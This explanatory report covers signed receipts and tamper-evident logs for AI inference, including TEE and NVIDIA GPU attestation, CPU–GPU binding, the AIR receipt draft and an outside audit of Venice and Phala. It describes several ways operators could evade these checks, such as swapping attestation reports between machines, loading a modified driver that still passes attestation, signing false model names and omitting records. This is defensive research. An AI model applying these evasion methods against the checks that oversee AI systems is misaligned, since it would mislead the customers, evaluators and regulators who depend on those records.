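# Hardware-backed audit trails for AI inference: signed receipts, tamper-evident logs and what they can prove

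## What a signed record of an inference is

An inference is one run of a trained AI model on one input, producing one output. When a company serves a model over the internet, the customer never sees the machines that run it. A signed record of an inference, or receipt, is a small file that identifies at least the model, the input and the output, and includes a digital signature covering all of them. An audit trail is a collection of these receipts, and it is hardware-backed if the signatures can be traced to a secret key inside a chip.

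Without a signed record, a customer, safety evaluator or regulator who sends a prompt gets back text and little evidence of how it was produced. The operator (the party that runs the hardware and serves the model) keeps logs but can also edit them. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, notes that when somebody disputes an AI decision, the party being questioned is often the one that wrote the record. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI on local devices, calls such server logs "self-certifying".

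The returned text holds some evidence about which model produced it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the advertised model on the auditor's own machine and scores how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Harmless configuration differences shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a common shift and then counts the remaining outliers. In tests with 200 requests, where a cheaper model had answered about a tenth, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, and the method caught nothing even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which rules out closed models. The result applies to the batch as a whole and doesn't show which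 model wrote a particular answer. Receipts are an attempt to provide evidence about individual answers.

### The building blocks

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so a fingerprint can stand in for a prompt or for the hundreds of gigabytes of weights in a large model. The fingerprint of the weights is called the model hash. A fingerprint hides the data only if the data are hard to guess. Chueayen warns that anyone can hash a list of likely prompts and look for a match.

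A signer creates a digital signature by combining a secret key with a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then run a check that succeeds only if that secret key produced the signature and the message has not changed since. If an operator signs "model A answered request 17" and someone edits 17 to 18, the check fails.

A certificate shows who owns the key, which the signature check alone does not. It is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. Several certificates can form a certificate chain. For example, a chip maker's main key might sign a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory's key might sign one for the key in a single chip. A verifier, the party that checks a record, can follow the chain from the maker's main key to the chip's key and needs to trust only the main key.

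Every such chain must start from something the verifier accepts without further proof. For hardware, this is the root of trust, the circuit and secret key in a chip from which all the chip's signed statements derive. One example is the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in most modern PCs. Its signing key never leaves the chip, so the PC's administrator can request a signature but cannot copy the key.

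A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, so the cloud company's host software cannot read that virtual machine's memory.

Isolation is of little use to outsiders if they can't tell what is running inside. The hardware therefore takes measurements, which are hashes of software or settings as they load. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one 48-byte register holds the hash of the software image, another covers the operating system's kernel, and a third covers the application. Changing even one line of the application changes the value in its register.

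An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that lists these measurements. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference model for the field, describes a healthcare system that sends patient records to another machine only after confirming that the machine is in a good state. The receiving machine supplies the evidence, a verifier compares it with the expected values, and the healthcare system uses the result to decide whether to send the records.

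An attestation from last month would still carry a valid signature, even if the operator had since replaced the software. So the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a reply that contains it, which shows that the reply was created after the nonce was sent. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another IETF draft, adds that the verifier must choose the nonce, because one chosen by the attesting side gives no protection against replay.

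### From prompt to receipt

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) scores grant applications. The system's sequence of steps shows where the hardware is used. "Silicon" below includes the chip maker's firmware.

1. Before any application arrives, the operator starts the workload, meaning the software that loads the model, runs it and signs the receipts. The processor measures this software as it loads. This is the work of silicon.
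2. The workload generates a new pair of keys for the session, in software. Silicon then signs an attestation that ties the new public key to the measurements.
3. An application comes in. Software hashes it and compares the result with a hash logged before the text entered the TEE.
4. Software joins the system prompt, the scoring rubric and the application into the full model input and hashes that too.
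5. The model runs. Silicon does the arithmetic, under the direction of software, and signs nothing.
6. Software hashes the output, which contains the scores, the reasons for them and a list of weaknesses.
7. Software packs the hashes, the measurement, the attestation and a timestamp from an outside authority into one bundle and signs it with the session key.

A verifier works through the same material in reverse. It checks the signature on the bundle, checks that the attestation covers the session key, and follows the certificate chain from the attestation to the chip maker. It then compares the measurements with those of the software it expected, and hashes its own copy of the application to see whether the hashes match.

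The hardware signs once, at the start of the session, and software signs each record after that. In AIR, too, the attestation usually dates from the start of the workload. Tsyrulnikov concludes that a receipt that passes every check shows that a key belonging to an attested workload signed the statements, but not that the inference took place when the hardware made its attestation. Software also produces some of the measurements. Intel TDX has four registers for measurements of software that loads after the initial image, and the guest software commonly writes to one of them and the workload to another.

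### What signs the record in current designs

The published designs differ in whose key signs the record. In AIR and the grant system, the attested workload holds the signing key. *EigenAI* (2026) uses the operator's key and makes hardware attestation optional. Its assurance comes from making the computation bit-for-bit reproducible, so that others can rerun it.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* comes closest to having hardware sign every record. For each inference, software assembles a list that includes the time, the hashes of the query and response, the hash of the model's files and the device's identifier. It passes the list to the TPM, which signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The key is well protected, but the list enters through a field that normally carries a verifier's nonce, and the TPM cannot check whether the contents are true. It will sign a wrong model hash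 if the software supplies one. In all four designs, software writes the record, and the hardware provides evidence about that software or protects the key.

No AI accelerator on sale appears to sign records of individual inferences on its own, though the evidence is indirect. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) searched the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock for a hardware-backed certificate that binds each output to its input, model weights and TEE, and found none. It found academic designs but no production-stage implementation, and gave the idea a rating that corresponds to roughly five to ten years of further research. The closest commercial feature is a signature from Anthropic and Google that covers only a model's intermediate reasoning. The survey covered companies that serve models, not chip makers, so it could have missed a chip feature that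 no service exposes. NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs do sign attestations, but these cover the state of the chip, not individual answers.

The gap is also to be expected from how accelerators work. An accelerator receives blocks of numbers and instructions for multiplying them, and only the software above it tracks where one customer's request ends and the next begins.

### Four questions about any record

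A verifier can ask four separate things about a record:

- Integrity: has anyone altered it since its maker signed it?
- Origin: who made it?
- Truth: did the inference happen as the record states, with that model, that input and that output?
- Completeness: does every inference that took place have a record?

A valid signature shows that a record has not been altered since it was signed. It also shows who signed it, provided the verifier knows whose key it is and the key has stayed secret. It does not show that the record is true or complete.

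An example receipt in Chueayen's draft records that a request for the model gpt-4o received the outcome "ALLOWED" at 10:15:30 on 23 April 2026. The signature is valid, and any software that follows the draft and trusts the matching test key must accept the receipt. But the receipt is a test file, and the request it describes almost certainly never existed. Its identifier is a row of zeros ending in 1. In the last 48 of the 64 characters of its request hash, the digits count down while the letters count up, a pattern that a hash function would essentially never produce from a real prompt. The signature shows only that a holder of the test key made the record and that nobody has altered it since. A dishonest operator could deliberately produce a false receipt with a valid signature, using software that runs a small model, writes a large model's name into the receipt and signs it.

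Attestation helps a verifier judge whether a receipt is true. If the signing key belongs to an attested workload, the verifier learns which program wrote the receipt and can ask whether that program would ever write a false model name, though answering requires someone to have read the program. Even then, according to Tsyrulnikov, the model hash does not by itself prove that the workload loaded the hashed files, and the hashes of request and response "do not prove that the response is the model's output for that input". *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a similar limit in the credentials that data centres issue to running programs, which authenticate the container but guarantee nothing about what the process inside will do next.

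Completeness is harder to prove, because a receipt can be valid even if the next one is missing. AIR numbers its receipts, but the count restarts whenever the workload does, and a compromised workload can write any number. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a log of signed decisions in ordinary software and reports that the signatures cannot stop the signer from suppressing records before sealing them into a batch, or from showing different histories to different people.

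Honest operators lose records as well. If the software releases an answer before storing the record, a crash in between destroys the evidence. Beshane measured how waiting for storage affects performance on an Apple M4 Pro. With records left in temporary memory, the system handled about 27,000 requests per second. When it waited for storage to confirm each record, throughput fell to about 240 requests per second, and the median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That delay is small compared with the several seconds a chatbot may take to answer, so it is not enough reason to skip the wait. The drop in throughput matters more to a large service.

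A verifier needs evidence from outside the receipts to detect deliberate omissions. Chueayen suggests comparing the receipts with a record that the issuer does not produce. Others propose public append-only logs that outsiders monitor.

### Who wants such records

Customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could advertise a model with 70 billion parameters but answer from one with 8 billion, or from a compressed copy of the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of such substitution among grey-market resellers, which claim to pass on official models to buyers who cannot easily get them directly. Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical question set, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own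 service and about 37% through the resellers. The identity checks are probabilistic, so a failure suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. The tests also covered only three resellers and provide little evidence about the large official providers.

Evaluators also worry that a safety result may come from a different model than the one named in the report. Zhang and colleagues found that models accessed through the resellers had harmfulness scores ranging from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high, and they identified 187 research papers that used such resellers. Careful evaluators can avoid resellers, but they will find it much harder to establish that the model an official provider submitted for testing is the one it serves to the public a month later.

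Treaty inspectors would face the hardest version of the problem. If states agreed to limit certain uses of AI, each would want evidence about inferences run in the others' data centres, where the operator has physical possession of the chips and a government's resources. Ansari lists agreements with verification among the settings where inference records might be useful, but concludes that none of the twenty mechanisms in the survey is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the hardware itself.

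Regulators want to reconstruct what a system did after something has gone wrong, and European Union law already includes a duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system once it is on the market and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, they must also show, among other things, the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention signatures, hardware or tamper-evidence, so on its wording alone, a log that the operator can edit would comply. The duty was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) moved the date to 2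 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Technical standards may require more than the Act does. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on log protection. A summary of the drafts by a German engineering association, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), mentions secure storage and strict access controls, with providers free to log in software or in hardware. Neither the European standard nor its international counterpart was final as of June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

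## NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs: how a chip vouches for its software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) in a CPU protects little of an AI model's work if the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) outside it. To address this, NVIDIA added a confidential-computing mode to the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation. In this mode the GPU keeps data in a protected region of its memory, encrypts its traffic with the CPU and can sign an attestation of its state. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists support on the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

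According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a GPU in confidential-computing mode also needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV. The CPU uses TDX or SEV to protect a virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and the operator assigns one or more GPUs to it. The workload runs in the virtual machine and sends its heavy arithmetic to the GPUs. A verifier therefore has to check both the CPU and the GPUs, which usually come from different makers.

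*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of the GPU's side. Because NVIDIA publishes few technical details, the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, modified the open-source parts of the driver (the software that controls the GPU), intercepted its messages to an H100 and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Some points remained unclear. For example, an NVIDIA talk and the patents name different internal processors as the one that handles attestation.

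### From the factory to the signed report

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the secret key. This device identity key is the GPU's root of trust.

When the GPU starts, it first runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip) before running it. Some of this firmware is stored in flash memory on the card, and the driver supplies some at every start. A signature check alone could let through an old release with a known flaw, since NVIDIA signed that one too. The GPU therefore also measures the firmware, so that a verifier can see which release is running.

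The GPU then combines its fused secret with those firmware measurements to produce its attestation key, so different firmware gives a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key to tie that key to this particular chip.

The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU set up a protected session using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a shared secret over a line that others can read. From this secret they derive separate keys for separate channels, 44 of them on an H100 according to Gu and colleagues. A firewall closes most of the GPU's control registers to the host. When the researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the register space from the host, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. They called on NVIDIA to explain what those registers do.

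The verifier then begins the attestation itself by collecting a chain of five certificates, running from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's main key. It replaces the chain's copy of NVIDIA's main certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. If the chain passes, the verifier requests a report that includes its fresh nonce. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, along with its firmware and driver versions, and signs the whole report with its attestation key.

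The verifier still needs the expected hashes. NVIDIA publishes these reference values in signed files for each release, under identifiers such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 (an example from an IETF wiki page). The verifier downloads the files for the versions named in the report and compares the hashes. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

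NVIDIA supplies nearly everything in this procedure: the chip, the key, the certificates, the firmware, the reference values and the revocation service. A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released, but outsiders can't easily find out what that firmware does because most of it is closed. This may satisfy a regulator in a country that trusts NVIDIA, but a treaty inspector from a country that doesn't would have reason to object.

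### What the GPU's report leaves out

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every item that NVIDIA's verification tools return after checking a GPU. Some items identify the device by hardware model and a unique number. Others give the firmware and driver versions or show whether the measurements matched. Two describe security settings: whether the GPU checks signatures at start-up and whether debugging is on. Most of the rest concern the nonce, the certificates and the reference files. The list has no separate entry for whether confidential mode is on. However, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) says that the signed report confirms it. The hashes of the GPU's configuration probably carry that information.

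Nothing in the list describes the weights, the input, the program or the output, so apart from the nonce, the report would be the same whether the GPU later ran a 70-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter model or a weather simulation.

The tools report a driver version and check a "driver" reference file, but passing this check does not show that the driver is unmodified. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, compiled a modified driver, loaded it and found that attestation still passed. A reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". Because the driver holds the session keys, a malicious driver could read or change everything that passes between the workload and a genuine GPU.

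### What the CPU's measurements add

The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the CPU's attestation has to cover it. With Intel TDX, one register holds a hash of the virtual machine's initial firmware, and four others can cover the software loaded later, including the operating system, the driver and the workload. These hashes are useful only if the verifier knows the expected values, which, unlike those for NVIDIA's firmware, differ for each customer's virtual machine.

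*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, tested whether an outsider could predict the expected values. CENSUS built a virtual machine from a public Ubuntu 24.04 image and ran it on an early-access Google Cloud machine with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs. It predicted the value of one of the later registers exactly. It could also reproduce the hash of the initial firmware with a Google tool, although part of that firmware's source code is not public. It did not predict another register, whose value depends on start-up events that are harder to reproduce. A verifier could therefore confirm a large part of the software stack from public material, but would have to trust some of Google's firmware.

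CENSUS also points out that Intel holds the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key, so Intel could certify a replacement key. CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on an attestation service's verdict.

The CPU's measurements can also cover the model's weights, but only indirectly. The measured workload can contain the expected hash of the weights, hash the weights as it loads them, and stop if the two hashes differ. A verifier who has read that code and sees the matching measurement then has good evidence about which weights went to the GPU. If the workload instead loads whatever file the operator puts in a certain folder, its measurement is the same for every model.

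Neither chip's attestation includes the individual prompts and answers, which is why the receipts in the next section are needed as well.

### Binding the two reports together

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU do not show that the two chips were working together. Suppose an operator has two machines. In the first, the expected software runs in a confidential virtual machine, but the GPU is in ordinary mode, so the operator can read and alter its memory. The second has an idle GPU in confidential mode. If a verifier collects the two reports separately, the operator can pass the GPU nonce to the second machine and return its GPU report with the first machine's CPU report, and both reports will be fresh and validly signed.

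Patidar and colleagues, of Manifold Labs and Intel, describe a way to prevent this. Manifold runs a cloud service called Targon on machines that belong to anonymous owners, so it cannot assume anything about them. Software inside the virtual machine obtains the GPU's report and places it in a field of the CPU's attestation that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The field holds only 64 bytes, too few for the full report, so it presumably contains a hash. The CPU's signature then covers both the GPU's report and the measurements of the software that fetched it. To slip in a report from another machine, the owner would have to change that software, which would change its measurements.

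Targon repeats the check about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time. It also uses attestation to control access to the virtual machine's encrypted disk. A key server releases the key only if the measurements match, so an owner who alters the start-up software can't unlock the disk. *C8s* (2026), a design for running many confidential machines as one cluster, likewise treats the CPU as the anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

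Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff are trying to standardise the attestation result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft for Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines a single signed verdict with one part for the CPU, one for the virtual machine and one for each GPU. An optional field records whether these components are "provably bound to each other", as true, false or unknown. A customer is supposed to release secrets only if every component is trusted and bound.

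The draft's sample verdict has an overall status of "affirming", the value for success, but its CPU section lists the platform's security version as out of date and cites two Intel security advisories. Although the sample doesn't describe a real machine, a verifier that checked only the overall status would miss the warning.

A larger limitation is that the draft assumes GPUs do not share confidential data with each other, so it does not cover the largest models, which need several GPUs that exchange data constantly. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, eight Hopper GPUs can already serve one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them is unencrypted; Blackwell encrypts it. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

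Even with good binding, the link still has some weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and an H100 encrypt the contents of their commands, but the host can read and change much of the surrounding bookkeeping. An attacker could repeat, reorder or drop commands without reading them. The researchers say this may partly undermine the integrity of what the GPU executes, though they did not demonstrate a changed model output. They also could not assess the main path for programs and data, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

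NVIDIA's white paper says the confidential-computing mode is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. It does promise protection against cheaper devices that tap the memory bus, but that protection depends partly on the CPU makers, and a later section on leaked attestation keys gives reason to doubt it. Denial of service is also out of scope. An operator can always switch a machine off, and no attestation will record inferences the operator runs on another machine.

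### The cost in speed

Operators have little reason to use the mode if it makes their GPUs much slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with an Intel Xeon 6767P and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice, once with the CPU and GPU protections on and once with them off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low figure, but they report bad results as well as good ones.

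| Model | GPUs | Serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | SGLang, patched | about 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | SGLang, patched | 2.8–3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | SGLang, patched | under 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | vLLM 0.22 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | SGLang, unpatched | 34–39% |

The large losses come from how widely used model-serving programs such as SGLang and vLLM communicate with the GPU, and hardly any come from the GPU's arithmetic. Each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. vLLM sends about 185 pieces to produce the next token (a word or part of a word) for each conversation it is handling, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. This extra time doesn't grow with the number of conversations, so it matters less when the server handles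 more of them at once. Software can also reduce it by bundling many pieces of work into one.

SGLang's loss had a different cause. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the last one. In confidential mode, unpatched SGLang waited for each transfer to finish, so the GPU was idle for longer. NVIDIA's patches restored the overlap.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that patches can't remove. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% of its performance on eight GPUs when answers were only 256 tokens long. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so the percentage loss is smaller when answers are longer. A separate test on four GPUs used 32,000-token prompts and short answers, with some optimisations switched off, and found a loss of 14.5%.

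Speed is therefore a weak reason to refuse attestation for a large model with patched software and answers of ordinary length. An operator with small models and standard software would have a better reason, at least until it updates. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation itself takes or how much it delays start-up, but that delay should matter little for receipts, since the hardware usually signs once per session rather than once per answer.

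### Services that show users the evidence

Apple was early to offer attested AI inference to the general public with Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024. The service runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and an iPhone will send a request only to a server whose attested software appears in a public log. Google followed in 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips in a protected environment that the user's device checks before connecting. Also in 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a study of how to build a confidential inference system in which only attested software could decrypt a customer's prompts.

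All three put privacy first. The check takes place before the prompt leaves the user's device, to show that nobody will be able to read the prompt. A customer who later wants to prove which model gave a certain answer needs a record that outlasts the connection. Ansari surveyed four large commercial interfaces, and none of them documents a hardware-backed record of this kind. A customer would need one if the operator lied about which model it had deployed, which Ansari lists among the threats that verification has to withstand.

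Smaller companies have given customers more access to attestations. Phala Network and Maple AI specialise in confidential inference on openly available models, and Venice, a broader AI service, sells it as one of several tiers. Their customers can download the attestations and check them, and at least one customer has done so in detail.

### An outside audit of Venice and Phala

The blog post *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* is by the developer of an open-source program that encrypts prompts to Venice on the user's computer. While improving the program's checks, the developer followed the chain of attestations as far as Venice allowed.

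A prompt passes through three protected machines. The user's computer encrypts it with a public key that appears in an Intel TDX attestation, so Venice's network carries only ciphertext. A gateway run by Phala decrypts the prompt inside a TEE, checks the attestation of the next machine, a router, and sends the prompt on over an encrypted connection tied to the key in that attestation. The router passes it to the GPU server. The user sees direct evidence only for the start of this chain and has to infer the rest from the fact that attested software made the later checks. The developer confirmed the chain through the second hop.

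The audit also found several gaps:

- The gateway ran a development version of its base software and assembled its program at start-up, partly from stored files. The attestation therefore did not contain a hash of the exact program that handled the prompts.
- Someone might have added a key that gives an administrator full remote access to the gateway, and the attestation would not show whether anyone had.
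- The measured settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
- On Venice's route, the software recorded the result of checking the next machine but did not stop if the check failed.
- No measurement covered the software that serves the model, or the model's weights.

The failure to stop is serious because the arrangement depends on each machine rejecting a bad successor. If one continues anyway, the user can infer little about the third machine from evidence about the first. The missing measurement of the weights is worse for an audit trail. Venice's attestation gave no hardware evidence of which model answered, so even a validly signed receipt from the gateway could only have repeated the model name that the next machine supplied.

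The developer still judged that the service offered much more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs. The post also cites Andrew Miller, who runs a dashboard that tests about twenty confidential-inference providers every day and compares their claims with their attestations. In a separate report on Venice, Miller also concluded that the attestation covered only parts of the path. Both audits were possible only because Venice and Phala publish evidence that outsiders can test.

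## The Attested Inference Receipt: one record, field by field

Attestations from a CPU and a GPU identify machines and software, but a customer who disputes an answer also needs a record of that answer. The Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) is a proposed format for that record. Its author, Tsyrulnikov of the company Cyntrisec, published the current 53-page version on 5 July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months unless its author renews it. AIR is not a standard, and because its intended status is "Informational", it would not become one even if the IETF published it as it is. Tsyrulnikov has also applied for a US patent on receipts of this kind and offers a royalty-free licence to anyone who implements the draft, according to *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR related to draft-tsyrulnikov-rats-attested-inference-receipt*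 (2026).

### What a receipt contains

An AIR receipt is a compact binary file, usually smaller than a kilobyte. It has 16 required fields and two optional ones, and a verifier must reject any receipt with a field outside that list. One signature covers them all. The signature shows that the workload made every statement, but some statements are much easier to check than others, so Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields into three classes:

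- Self-asserted: only the workload's word supports the field.
- Externally corroborable: someone who has the matching item, such as the original prompt, can check the field against it.
- Attestation-corroborable: the field becomes evidence once a verifier has validated the hardware's attestation and compared the two.

| Field | Content | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the model's files | Externally corroborable |
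| Request hash | Hash of the input | Externally corroborable |
| Response hash | Hash of the output | Externally corroborable |
| Nonce (optional) | Random number from the verifier | Externally corroborable, but only by whoever sent it |
| Attestation hash | Hash of the hardware's attestation document | Attestation-corroborable |
| Measurements | Copies of the hardware's measurement registers | Attestation-corroborable |
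| Time | When the inference finished, to the second | Self-asserted |
| Sequence number | Count of receipts since the workload started | Self-asserted |
| Receipt identifier | A 16-byte value unique to the receipt | Self-asserted |
| Issuer, model name, model version, policy version | Text that the operator chooses | Self-asserted |
| Running time, peak memory | Milliseconds and megabytes | Self-asserted |
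| Security mode | "production" or "evaluation" | Self-asserted |
| Format identifier, hashing method (optional) | Which version of AIR applies, and how to reproduce the model hash | Self-asserted |

The workload copies the measurements into the receipt and signs them with its own key, so they aren't hardware evidence on their own. Until a verifier compares them with the attestation, they could be any values.

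The security mode is weaker still. A dishonest workload would write "production", so a verifier should never count that value in a receipt's favour. The field is useful only to an honest test system, which can write "evaluation" so that nobody mistakes its receipts for real ones. According to Tsyrulnikov, earlier work on the token format that AIR uses included a field in which a device stated its own security level. The IETF working group removed it because such a statement proves nothing.

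### Tying the signing key to the workload

A valid signature from an unknown key proves little, because anyone could generate a key pair on a laptop, write a receipt in the right format and include the hash of somebody else's genuine attestation. AIR defends against this with key binding, in which the workload creates the signing key inside the TEE and the hardware includes the matching public key in the attestation it signs. If the public key that verifies the receipt matches the one in the attestation, the verifier knows that the receipt came from the attested workload or from someone who extracted its key.

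The two platforms that AIR supports do this differently. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the workload puts the 32-byte public key into a free field of the attestation document. On Intel TDX the 64-byte free field has to cover several things at once, so the workload fills it with a hash:

field = SHA-512(label, platform, version, connection key, receipt key, nonce, other evidence)

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The connection key secures the link between the client and the workload, and the other evidence is optional. The verifier receives the inputs separately, recomputes the hash and rejects the attestation if the result differs. Each input has a fixed length or is preceded by its length, so two different sets of inputs cannot produce the same string of bytes when joined.

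Tsyrulnikov also forbids any other use of the signing key. If the same key signed login tokens, for example, an attacker might be able to pass off one kind of signed message as the other.

### What verification covers

The draft divides verification into four layers, and a receipt must pass each one before the verifier moves on:

1. Structure: the file has the prescribed format, uses the one permitted signature method and is no larger than 65,536 bytes.
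2. Signature: the signature matches the contents under the public key that the verifier holds.
3. Contents: every required field is present and has the right length, and there are no unknown or duplicate fields. A model hash of all zeros fails.
4. Policy: the verifier applies its own rules about how old a receipt may be, which model and platform it expects, whether the nonce is the one it sent, and whether it has seen the receipt's identifier before.

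A receipt can pass all four layers without anyone looking at the hardware's attestation. Tsyrulnikov's sample receipt records a run of a small model, minilm-l6-v2, that took 77 milliseconds and used at most 0 megabytes of memory. Any real run uses some memory, so the zero is presumably a placeholder, but the sample still passes every layer.

To conclude that a receipt came from a TEE, a verifier must also obtain the attestation document, validate it against the chip vendor's certificates and find the signing key in it. It must then compare every measurement in the receipt with the attestation, byte for byte, and decide whether those values belong to software it trusts. It must reject hardware that is in debug mode or has out-of-date firmware, and it needs a nonce or a list of past identifiers to catch replayed receipts. The draft requires verifiers to report whether they did all this or checked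 only the four layers, so that nobody presents a signed log entry as hardware evidence.

On TDX, an AIR receipt must include the registers that describe the platform, but the registers that identify the workload are optional. If a receipt omits the workload registers, everything else in it can match the attestation without identifying the program that produced the response. Verifiers therefore have to require those registers explicitly.

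### A disputed answer

Suppose a clinic uses a hosted model to check prescriptions. It sends a patient's medication list, asks whether a new drug is safe to add, and is told that it is. The patient has a bad reaction. The operator insists its model would have flagged the interaction and suggests the clinic altered the reply. The service runs on Nitro, and the clinic has kept its request, the reply, the receipt and the nonce it sent.

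The clinic can check part of the receipt alone. It hashes the request and the reply, compares the results with the receipt, and checks that the nonce is its own. If the model's developer publishes a hash of the model's files, the clinic can compare that too. The hashes cover exact bytes, so a copy of the reply that lost a line break when someone pasted it into the patient's record will not match. The operator may have mixed a secret random value, called a salt, into the hashes to stop strangers from guessing short answers. The clinic then needs the salt too, and should ask for it before any dispute.

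Next, the clinic checks the hardware attestation. The receipt contains only a hash of the attestation document, so the clinic must have saved the document or get it from the operator. It checks the document's signature against Amazon's main certificate, then confirms that the document's hash matches the one in the receipt and that the document contains the receipt's signing key. It then compares the document's measurements with those of the operator's published software. If everything matches, that software signed the receipt inside a genuine enclave.

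The operator could still deny running the enclave. If the software is public, anyone with an Amazon account can run the same image, get the same main measurements and enter any name in the issuer field, which is free text. Two further Nitro registers record the account role under which the enclave runs and the machine instance. Tsyrulnikov recommends including them where several customers share a platform and these identities matter. A clinic that wants receipts it can use against the operator should insist on both.

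The clinic relies on the workload for the rest. It can't check the time, or that the reply came from the model whose hash appears in the receipt rather than a smaller one. It also can't tell whether hidden instructions from the operator changed the answer, because AIR has no separate field for the system prompt.

The clinic can therefore refute the charge that it altered the reply. If it suspects that a cheaper model wrote the reply, the receipt is only as reliable as the software that signed it. A court's expert would also know less than the clinic about timing, because a nonce shows freshness only to the party that chose it. The expert would need outside evidence, such as an independent timestamp, that the clinic did not obtain the receipt later.

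### Four assumptions and what follows from them

Tsyrulnikov lists four assumptions behind any claim that a receipt came from a TEE:

1. The hardware measures software correctly, isolates its memory and protects the attestation key.
2. The workload hashes the data it actually processed and fills in the other fields truthfully.
3. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to the attested workload.
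4. The verifier can obtain the attestation and validate it against the chip vendor's certificates.

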